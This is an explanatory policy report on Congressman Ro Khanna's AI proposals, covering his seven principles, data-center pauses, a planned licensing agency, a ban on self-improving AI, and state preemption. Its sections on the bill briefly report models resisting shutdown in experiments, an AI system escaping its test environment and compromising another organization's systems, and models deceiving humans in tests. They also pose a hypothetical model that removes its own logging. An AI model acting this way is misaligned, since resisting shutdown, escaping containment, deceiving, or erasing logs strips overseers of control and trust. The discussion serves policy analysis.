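# Ro Khanna on federal AI regulation and safety guardrails

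## Who is Ro Khanna, and how does he weigh innovation against regulation?

Ro Khanna is the Democratic congressman for California's 17th district, in Silicon Valley. He wants the federal government to regulate the most powerful AI systems, tax the wealth they create and spend part of the money on jobs. He is a lawyer who grew up in Pennsylvania, served as a deputy assistant secretary in the Commerce Department from 2009 to 2011, and has sat in the House since 2017 (Voteview, *KHANNA, Ro (1976-)*). His district includes Milpitas, Sunnyvale, Cupertino and Santa Clara (San José Spotlight, 2026). He told the economist Paul Krugman that the companies in and around it are worth about $18 trillion (Krugman, 2026, *Talking With Ro Khanna*). The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that he would become ranking member, the senior Democrat, on the House select committee on competition with China.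 He has not ruled out running for president in 2028.

Khanna's safety proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests these models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Congress has passed no general AI law, but states have passed their own, which has led to a debate in Washington over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Khanna also worries about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, with each version better able to produce the next. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban RSI until federal safeguards exist.

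Khanna told an Axios summit in Washington in September 2025 that "we have no regulation" of AI, and asked why tech companies should have carte blanche. His remark was true of Congress but overstated, since some states had already passed AI laws. Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* also reports that he compared AI to electricity. He was optimistic about what it could do for disease and education, but he wanted safeguards and feared that it would deepen the country's economic divides. He does not support every proposed rule, however, and in 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

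### Seven principles and a label

He set out his position most fully on February 20, 2026, at a Stanford University town hall with Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Khanna (2026) adapted the speech for Fox News, and in April Khanna (2026), in *AI for the People*, expanded it into a manifesto for The Nation, a left-wing magazine. In both versions he lists the same seven principles:

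1. Keep humans in the loop, beginning with drivers on self-driving trucks.
2. Make every large company bargain with its workers.
3. Stop taxing workers more heavily than machines, and pay every American an annual dividend for the data they generate.
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration, a federal jobs program in the spirit of the New Deal, and open 1,000 trade schools and tech institutes.
5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them.
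6. Curb the algorithms that spread hate online.
7. Regulate advanced models through a federal agency and mandatory third-party verification, meaning safety checks by a body independent of the company that built the model.

Khanna's figures differ between Fox and The Nation. On Fox, about 19 billionaires hold $3.4 trillion, or 12.5% of a year's US output; in The Nation, they hold $3.3 trillion, or 10%. These figures imply a US economy of roughly $27 trillion in one case and $33 trillion in the other, so at least one pair is wrong. He puts the number of truck drivers at risk at 3.5 million on Fox and 3.6 million in The Nation. A change in the sixth principle matters more. On Fox, he would end platforms' legal immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act only for violent content that they amplify, while in The Nation he would eliminate Section 230.

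Most of the list concerns work and money, and those proposals are meant to work together. Companies now pay as much as 30% in taxes when they hire people and 5% or less on digital tools, according to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Khanna cites in The Nation (on Fox the second figure is "about zero"). Khanna would narrow that gap by taxing tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Workers would bargain over how their company uses AI and whether they share the gains as higher pay or a shorter week. Anyone who still lost a job to AI could take a public one, funded by the token tax and a wealth tax. By May he was promoting a program called Work for America, which would hire a million people. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) quoted a California labor leader who found it far more developed than Governor Gavin Newsom's order on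 AI and workers.

The token tax is the weak part of Khanna's proposal. In the manifesto, he aims it at businesses that displace labor but gives no test for identifying them, and a flat tax on tokens would hit a cancer laboratory as hard as a call center.

Khanna calls his position "AI democratist" and contrasts it with those of accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and doomers, who expect it to end in catastrophe. He explained the term at most length in a May 2026 interview with the Bucks County Beacon, a news site in the county where he grew up. He said refusing to use AI would be like refusing electricity. He argued that the public should govern AI through an agency that can impose real penalties, and that the working and middle classes should benefit from it. He stopped short of supporting government control of the industry, partly because Donald Trump might be the one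 in control.

Accelerationists and doomers disagree about how fast to go and how dangerous AI is, whereas "democratist" concerns who decides and who gains, so it isn't quite a midpoint between them. A democratic public could choose a rapid build-out or a complete stop. The label therefore fits both Khanna's promise in February not to slow innovation and his proposal in September to ban self-improving AI.

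### From public money to foreign markets

Khanna's case for having both rules and growth starts with history. He told Krugman that the National Science Foundation paid for ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that helped launch modern AI, and that government money supported the digital library project that led to Google. The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) reported his concession that entrepreneurs worked hard and took risks, though they built on public investment. He concludes that Silicon Valley owes the country something.

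The history is fair, but it does not settle how much the industry owes. Private money now far exceeds the early grants; Angelo (2026), in *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, put the largest cloud companies' infrastructure commitments at $700 billion. A debt to taxpayers is a reason for taxes and perhaps for a jobs program, but not for safety checks, which a dangerous model would need even if its maker had never received public money. The case for those checks has to rest on the harm that AI might do, a separate argument that gets only a few lines in the speech.

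Khanna thinks AI could help cure cancer and rare diseases, cut the cost of housing, medicine and education, and make it easier to open a factory. He doesn't quantify these benefits. The bigger they are, the more people lose if they are delayed, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made roughly that point when he debated Khanna at Stanford on April 9. Lee (2026) reported in *Huang and Khanna* that Huang warned about "premature regulation" and said there would be regret if fear drove AI out of industry. Khanna answered that other industries succeed under regulation, and that well-crafted rules would make American AI the best and the safest.

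Khanna wants rules that spread the gains from AI, and in both versions of the speech he says he does not aim to slow innovation. Whether safety checks would slow it depends largely on how long they take and which models they cover. Protecting jobs without slowing innovation is harder, because a law requiring a paid driver in every self-driving truck removes much of the reason to buy one. Khanna partly acknowledged this to Krugman, noting that elevator operators lasted a long time and arguing that judging only by efficiency harms social cohesion. The trade-off is respectable, but he has been unclear about how long it would last. He spoke to Krugman of keeping drivers for "a number of years," while in The Nation he described them staying in charge as pilots do, with no end date.

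The last step in Khanna's argument, which appears only in the Fox version, is that foreign markets will open to American models if they are safe and protect privacy. This is the weakest part of his case, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Khanna himself. The day before the speech, he told Krugman that Qwen and other Chinese models were spreading because they are open source, which has nothing to do with safety. In December 2026 he told a shadow hearing, a session that the minority party holds without the committee's majority, that Chinese models have far fewer constraints against misuse in cyberattacks and might still become the world's default. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) also reports him saying that Congress cannot regulate and tax AI if the best AI isn't American. In February he argued that good rules would help America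 win, but by December he was arguing that America had to win in order to have rules. Both can be true, but the second gives opponents of any costly rule a new argument.

### Data centers: conditions, then pauses

Khanna has had to choose whether to support a moratorium on new data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. At Stanford, Sanders called for one to slow AI down and protect workers while policymakers catch up. Khanna wanted to "steer" AI instead, and Gambino, in *‘Slow this thing down’*, described his preference for a "Singapore model", under which companies could keep building if they used renewable energy, saved water and paid for their electricity. In April he again declined to back a moratorium, and Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026) reported a further condition, investment in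 local infrastructure. Singapore is an awkward example because its government set its conditions after a pause. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and reopened applications in 2022 on strict efficiency terms.

The dispute is partly about leverage. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt AI data center construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, argues that Congress is far behind the technology and that a handful of billionaires should not decide its future in the meantime. A halt would give the industry a reason to want legislation. Khanna's conditions would let building continue, but someone has to enact them first. He conceded some of this in May, when he told the Bucks County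 Beacon that "maybe we do need a moratorium" if companies would not comply.

By August, he had shifted toward pausing data centers. After touring 15 Pennsylvania counties, he told reporters that the anger there had surprised him, and he called for a pause in the state until it adopted protections. "Some of my own constituents aren't going to like that," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*, 2026). On August 6 he introduced a resolution affirming communities' right to reject any data center, keep data centers 2,500 feet from homes and schools, and adopt statewide pauses (Rep. Ro Khanna's office, *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights*, 2026). Later that month he also backed pauses in Michigan and Wisconsin, which Axios called a shift (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). He did not directly address Sanders's separate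 call to stop building machines that humans cannot control.

Khanna and Sanders are now closer, but they still want different things from a pause. Sanders would use a pause on data centers to slow AI. Khanna's pauses would end once a state had protected residents' electricity bills and water and given them a say, regardless of what AI models could do by then.

### The investors and the left

Some tech investors doubt that Khanna should be regulating them. They call him a taker, he told Krugman, or a Peter Keating, after the mediocre architect in Ayn Rand's novel *The Fountainhead*, and one person at a meeting asked him why the country needs a government at all when innovators could allocate the capital. His support for a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires added to the hostility. Khanna responds to the name-calling by citing the history of public investment and joking that nobody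 can call the man who represents a $20 trillion district a socialist. He would exempt voting shares from the tax, and he told Krugman that parts of the measure had drawn legitimate criticism. He disputes that Silicon Valley is emptying out, pointing to venture capital that he puts at about 37 times Austin's.

A more serious objection is that rules will let China take the lead in AI. Khanna said in February that computing power, talent and the right balance on open source matter more to the race than skipping safety standards, and that companies have always found such arguments "awfully convenient" for avoiding labor and environmental rules. He may be right about the companies' motives, but their argument could still be correct. Even if other factors matter more, regulation could still hurt the US position in the race.

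Critics on the left say he does too little. Common Dreams' *Khanna Introduces 'Data Center Bill of Rights' For Communities* pointed out that his resolution is nonbinding and that other proposals go further, while Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, treated it and Ocasio-Cortez's bill as rival visions for the party. More than seven in ten Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data center near them, which supports a local veto at least as well as a national moratorium. On November 17, after the party had won both chambers of Congress, a group of House Democrats again pressed for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

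The most damaging criticism of the jobs plan came in Fortune magazine, where Angelo noted that it left out people who have already graduated in fields that AI threatens. Trade schools do little for someone with a new accounting degree. Khanna replied that college should cost less, that Medicare for All would create work in health care, and that companies would need lawyers to deal with AI governance. Cheaper college would help future students more than recent graduates. The Economic Policy Institute estimated in 2020 that a single-payer system would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in insurance and billing and create demand for 2.3 million health workers. That is a net gain of half a million jobs, but many of the new ones would require clinical training that these graduates lack, and the lost jobs would include the kind of office work they trained for.

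## What federal regulator and safety rules does he propose?

Khanna wants a federal agency with the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous AI model. He reached that position in stages over 2026, starting with the seventh principle of his April manifesto. There he compared the agency he wanted to those for nuclear energy and aviation and called for more than CAISI's voluntary testing. He did not explain what the verifiers would check or what would happen to a model that failed.

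The comparison with nuclear energy and aviation supplies some of this detail, because in both industries a company needs permission before it exposes the public to the risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can fly passengers in it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The FAA is part of the Transportation Department, while Congress made the NRC an independent commission. In June Khanna said the AI agency should be independent of the president, which would make it more like the NRC. That independence may not protect it much, since Trump fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025, a month after the Supreme Court let him remove members of two other independent boards while they challenged their dismissals.

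In August, Khanna wrote to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, urging it to adopt policies "that align with the principles of human dignity and equality," according to the news service The Center Square. He wrote that AI should not lead to mass unemployment, that a few companies or individuals should not control the algorithms and data, and that everyone should have a stake in the wealth and the decisions. He raised the same economic concerns in his Stanford speech. The letter is not binding, and in the published passages he does not ask for any particular safety test. At the time, no federal AI framework had made it out of committee in either chamber of Congress.

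His tone changed on September 10, after a safety researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Khanna (2026) wrote on Substack that the government was "asleep and out of touch" and listed five things it must do:

1. Establish a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes.
2. Certify in advance that humans can contain a model, which includes having a kill switch and requiring human permission for rewriting.
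3. Make companies liable for AI agents that act on the open network, and require insurance.
4. Impose criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.
5. Hold oversight hearings with researchers, and protect whistleblowers among AI engineers and researchers.

In April Khanna asked for verification without attaching a penalty, but now he would make it a crime for a company to skip it. The whistleblower protections come last on the list, but they are important because a new agency would depend heavily on people inside the labs to learn what the labs were doing.

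### The Human Control Over AI Act

Eighteen days later, CNBC reported on the bill from a summary Khanna had provided. Stan (2026) described the bill's parts for the technology site The Next Web in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Neither outlet had seen the bill itself, so the September coverage shows what Khanna intends, but the definitions that would determine how the law works are still missing.

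Khanna said he drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits rather than on what AI executives asked for, and wanted to "give voice to the AI safety community." He consulted Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures what AI models can do; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone; and Palisade Research, known for experiments in which models resisted shutdown.

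The best-known part is the temporary ban on RSI, which also covers models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The ban is meant to prevent loss of control, in which a system changes faster than people can check it and they can no longer correct it or turn it off. It would end only once federal guardrails were in place and the agency had approved the activity, so it would be permanent if the agency never approved anything. The lab would presumably be held responsible for a violation, though Stan reported no penalty specific to the ban.

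The scope of the ban is the hardest drafting problem in the bill. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, pointed out when announcing a separate bill that the largest labs increasingly use their own AI systems to run experiments, write code and drive research. A model that writes part of its successor's training code is already helping to improve the next version, though people are still involved. If the ban covers that, it would halt ordinary work at every frontier lab. If it covers only changes that a model makes without human approval, a lab could comply by having an engineer click "approve" on thousands of changes that nobody has time to read.

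Everything else would require a license. The agency would write safety rules for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and each company would need its permission to train a model and to deploy one. The deployment license protects the public from an unsafe product, but the training license is probably the most valuable part of the bill because it deals with dangers that arise before there is a product. Whitesides's office described an AI system that broke out of its test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organization's live systems. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so at that stage the agency would mostly be judging the lab's precautions.

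Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report straight to the agency, to catch companies that hide bad test results or fail to look for them. The NRC similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. The 737 MAX is a warning, because the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification work before two crashes killed 346 people. Reporting to the agency is therefore the right arrangement, and it is firmer than April's "third-party verification", which might have meant a firm chosen by the lab. It is unclear who would hire and pay the auditors, or whether the public would see their findings.

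The agency would also set containment standards for sandboxes (sealed test environments), air gaps (which cut a computer off from outside networks), and kill switches. These measures are meant to address the risk of a model escaping the lab and spreading across the internet. The lab would have to build them, and an employee who disabled them would be breaking the law. A kill switch can't stop a copy running on computers outside the lab's control, so it is a poor fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

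The rules for advanced chips are the vaguest part of his proposal. They are probably meant to stop companies from training models in secret, since frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips and hardware is easier to track than software. They could apply to the labs, cloud companies or chipmakers such as Nvidia, which is headquartered in Khanna's district.

Criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. These penalties target people who cut corners under pressure. An executive who orders an illegal release could face charges, but one who sets a deadline that engineers can meet only by skipping a safeguard might not. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity, which is mostly symbolic because the threat of a trial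 is unlikely to deter anyone willing to take that risk. Stan's account doesn't include the whistleblower protections that were on Khanna's list less than three weeks earlier. Leaving them out would be a serious mistake, because an engineer who can face charges for disabling a safeguard needs a safe way to report the boss who asked for it.

Finally, companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. This protects outsiders if a developer cannot pay for the damage its model does, and it gives insurers a reason to demand safer models. Insurance suits moderate disasters, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers, better than larger ones. Congress has long required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, but it also capped what they owe because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. No insurer can compensate anyone for extinction. Stan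 reported no minimum amount of coverage, and it is unclear whether developers would be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a lab wants its model to rewrite its own training code, test each change on a small scale and keep the changes that work. Under the September 10 list, the lab could probably go ahead if it had certified containment and an engineer approved each rewrite. The bill would make it wait until the agency existed, had written its guardrails and had approved the project. The agency might check that the sandbox was sealed and the kill switch worked, and the auditors would monitor the runs. The lab would need a license to train the improved model, and a second license and insurance to release it. An engineer who turned off the logging to speed up the work would face criminal penalties.

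If the model rewrote itself and removed the logging, and nobody noticed for a week, neither offense would seem to apply, because no employee disabled anything and nobody deployed an unauthorized system. The company might lose its license, or its insurer might pay for any damage. But the summary leaves unclear who would be responsible for a change that no person made, which is the situation the ban is supposed to prevent.

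### Has he introduced it?

There is no sign that Khanna has filed the Human Control Over AI Act. His office's *Press Releases* from July 28 to November 24 include a child care bill and a bill to refund Americans for the cost of the war in Iran, but not this act. That is not proof, since members do not announce everything they file, but no bill number or list of cosponsors has turned up either.

No thresholds have been found either, and they matter more. Stan named four companies, but a law would normally need a general test, such as the computing power used to train a model. Without one, readers can't tell whether the bill would cover Meta, a well-funded startup or a Chinese model that American companies download. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Khanna will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers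 but Trump will still have a veto.

### The rival bills

Khanna's bill is less drastic than one that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled five days before the CNBC report. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies that try to get around the bans and pauses.

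The Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans. Models have already shown that ability in tests, so the bill could ban some existing ones if read strictly. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, stopped short of endorsing the bill and asked for something more measured.

Khanna's proposal would let most development continue under license, while Sanders and Casar would stop it first. The difference could be small in practice. If training required a license from the day Khanna's bill became law, and the agency took two years to hire staff and write rules, training would pause for those two years. He would need a transition rule to avoid that, and the September coverage doesn't describe one.

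Three other proposals are further along than Khanna's in that people can read and debate their terms. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder than Khanna's plan because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, much like Khanna's deployment license. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the closest to Khanna's bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Khanna goes further by proposing a ban on self-improving AI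 and criminal penalties. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would also lack the independence from the president that he asked for in June.

Parts of his plan exist as narrower bipartisan bills, which may have a better chance of passing. Representative Lieu, a California Democrat, announced an AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Moran, a Republican cosponsor, that would also require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records. Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the government monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Khanna would ban self-improvement, but his agency would need much the same monitoring to enforce the ban or to know when to lift it.

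In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources saw only one AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. It came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. AI labs and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on the draft. Khanna built his own bill around the advice of safety nonprofits, so he can more credibly claim independence from the industry, but he has fewer obvious allies to help pass it.

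### Objections to licensing

Blake Scholl, the founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objects to the nuclear comparison because, he says, regulation stifled nuclear power. The history partly supports him, since the NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. But regulation was only one cause. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose. Aviation is a better example for Khanna, because air travel grew enormously under strict certification. But the FAA also banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

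The danger Scholl identifies is real. A licensing agency has reason to say no, because the public blames a regulator for a crash but seldom notices a product that never arrived. Khanna's general answer, in his April debate with Huang, is that other industries succeed under regulation. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, made the same point in support of the Kill Switch Act: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." That argument works for a kill switch, which a company can build while continuing its research. It is less convincing for a license, because a company has to stop and wait for one. Deadlines for the agency's decisions would help, but Stan reported none.

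A more fundamental objection comes from Sam Liccardo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in the House. In May, before Khanna had outlined his bill, Liccardo (2026) argued in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* that traditional regulation cannot contain AI's risks. Developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do, which limits what any test can prove. Criminals can also trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and an AI agent can go wrong on its own. A certificate might therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe.

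Liccardo would have CAISI identify the safest practices in the industry for each type of risk. Companies that matched them would get protection from state-law liability for that risk, and CAISI would tighten the requirements as practices improved. This would reward companies for being safer than their rivals, and Congress would not have to set a standard that might be obsolete within a year.

He is right about testing, but his own plan also depends on it. CAISI could not identify the safest models without tests that he considers unreliable, and the safest model on the market might still be dangerous. This objection applies less to Khanna's containment rules than to his certification, because regulators do not need to understand a model to require that it stay off the internet during testing or that someone be able to unplug it. Once a company releases a model to millions of people, though,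 containment mostly ends, and the license is only as reliable as the tests used to grant it.

Conservatives have offered competition as the alternative. In *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires*, on the website Townhall, Bolt (2026) replied that Trump's AI accord does not require trusting them, because it promotes competitive safety measures. Competition does reward some kinds of safety, since a business will drop a model that deletes its files or leaks its customers' data. But a business has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and a lab that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

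Khanna's reply at his December shadow hearing, according to IANS, was that "AI companies will not regulate themselves." He offered no evidence for this, but OpenAI has given him some support. Gold reported that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked in September to work with Congress on national AI safety regulation, citing OpenAI's own models and research. OpenAI may hope to shape the rules in its favor, but it was not arguing that competition made them unnecessary.

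## Does he want states to keep their own AI laws?

Khanna wants states to keep their AI laws while there is no federal law to replace them. He has not said whether states should keep them once Congress passes one. In 2024, before the fight over preemption began, he helped stop a proposed AI law in California.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 was a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to prevent catastrophes such as an AI model helping someone perfect a biological weapon. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Developers would have had to test those models, limit any serious risks they found, include a way to shut the models down completely, and undergo a yearly outside audit.

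Khanna came out against it that August. In a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he agreed that AI needed legislation but called this bill "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses." He wanted to start with labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust law, which would do little about the threat of a biological weapon.

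On August 15 he and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose led the effort, and a follow-up letter by Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) names Khanna among the signers. They argued that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit" for the risk to California's economy, as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported. They also complained that it focused on the most extreme harms at the expense of addressing deepfakes and disinformation. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

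The complaint about small businesses was weaker than it sounds. Few small businesses spend $100 million training a model, and Wiener had already exempted developers who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's. The better argument was that the bill could hurt startups indirectly, because many build on models that larger companies give away, and those companies might stop if they were liable for what strangers did with them. The signers called it unreasonable "to expect developers to completely control what end users do," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

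That drawback is real, but Khanna's plan now has it too. Outside audits and a shutdown switch were central to SB 1047, and both are in the Human Control Over AI Act, which adds licenses and criminal penalties. In 2024 he opposed a milder version of what he proposed in 2026. He may now take the danger more seriously, or he may think such rules are worth the drawback only if they are national. He does not seem to have explained the change.

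His opposition to SB 1047 is not good evidence that he favored preemption. Lofgren and Eshoo argued in their follow-up letter that states should defer to Congress on this subject, but Khanna did not sign that letter. His own statement criticized the bill's contents and did not question California's right to pass it. Supporters of the bill saw little difference between the two objections. Writing for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state. A little over a year later, Khanna cited gridlock in Congress as his own reason to leave states alone.

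Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It relies on disclosure and drops the vetoed bill's requirements for outside audits and a kill switch. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

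Khanna endorsed SB 53 as one of about 80 House Democrats who signed a letter dated November 26, 2025. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), calls the law "a common-sense framework" that protects the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers. That description addresses his main objections to SB 1047. No separate statement by him on SB 53 has turned up.

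### The moratorium and Trump's order

The House's 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Khanna told The Verge, a technology news site, that it would prevent states from protecting workers and consumers. His examples were deepfakes, social media and the algorithms that landlords use to set rents. All three concern how people use AI rather than how a lab builds a frontier model.

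In a June 5 letter, also published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), California Democrats similarly objected to blocking state rules "without any meaningful federal alternative." It is unclear whether Khanna signed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Republican leaders then tried to put it in the annual defense bill, which prompted the November letter that Khanna did sign. The signers cited Utah, which passed an AI law in 2024 and updated it a year later to deal with mental health chatbots, as proof that states can adapt quickly. They also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. The poll is weaker support than they suggest, because a person could want those rules and prefer that the federal government set them.

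According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025), Khanna said in a December 1 interview that Congress was unlikely to pass meaningful AI legislation, so blocking the states would close the only open route to regulation. He also argued that states should serve as laboratories for policy and used the debate over SB 1047 as an example, even though he had asked the governor to veto that bill.

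Ten days later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, after Congress had again declined to act. Khanna attacked the order in his April manifesto, writing that it authorized the Justice Department to sue states over their laws and directed regulators to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. He predicted that state attorneys general would "win their share of court battles."

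He is probably right about the courts. Shatorah Roberson, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told reporters that a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding can still deter legislatures, but this order does not seem to have deterred many. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings.

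Khanna also wrote that "merely saying no" to Trump was not enough and that Democrats needed an alternative, including a strong federal agency. He was advising them on how to win over independents and some Republicans. He did not offer to give up state laws in exchange for the agency or say what would happen to those laws once it existed.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would set federal safety rules and, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it.

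Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office said the draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the account from Trahan's office is more reliable because she co-wrote the draft.

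In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the new rules, although the Washington Examiner noted that the federal government could override a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

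Khanna does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. The draft included the mandatory third-party verification he had asked for in April, and it would have left states free to act on rents, deepfakes and social media, the examples he gave The Verge. It would also have overridden the central parts of SB 53.

Others quickly objected, including Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, who told the Washington Examiner that the draft would trade away state protections for children, consumers and civil rights "for nothing in return." That is too harsh, because the draft would have required outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Bullock (2026) was fairer in *Congress Should Do Something*, calling the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad.

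Haworth has a point about the boundary, however. Suppose a state requires companies to train their chatbots not to encourage suicide. The law is meant to protect users, but it governs how developers build the model. A company would have every reason to argue in court that this counts as regulating development, and the case might take most of the three years to resolve.

### The case for one national rule

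A lab may train a frontier model on computers in several states and then sell the same model in all of them, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with problems like this. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that 50 states "running in 50 different directions" would be hard on startups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). A large company can spread its legal costs over billions of dollars in sales, while a startup may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and an engineer.

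Safety is another argument for federal rules. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out in 2024 that if California restricted the release of a dangerous open-source model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They added that only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries. Khanna's ban on self-improving AI would have the same weakness if a state enacted it, since a lab could move that research to another state.

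Sacks's complaint about state AI laws in 2025 was close to Khanna's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 would punish small companies.

The argument about startups does not fit the Obernolte-Trahan draft very well, though. State frontier laws mainly target the largest developers, which can afford to comply, so the draft would mostly help the companies that need it least. A startup is more likely to run into different state rules on chatbots, hiring tools or deepfakes, and the draft would leave all of those in place. The training-data law is an exception, since it also covers small developers.

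Uniformity also requires a rule. The ten-year moratorium would have treated every company alike by removing state protections without replacing them, which is why so many people who disagree about federal regulation could oppose it together. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. According to Transformer, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, would not override stronger state laws.

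### Floor or ceiling

Opponents of the moratorium hold at least three different views:

1. Congress should not override state laws while it has no rules of its own.
2. Congress may override them if its own rules are strong enough, which makes the federal rules a ceiling.
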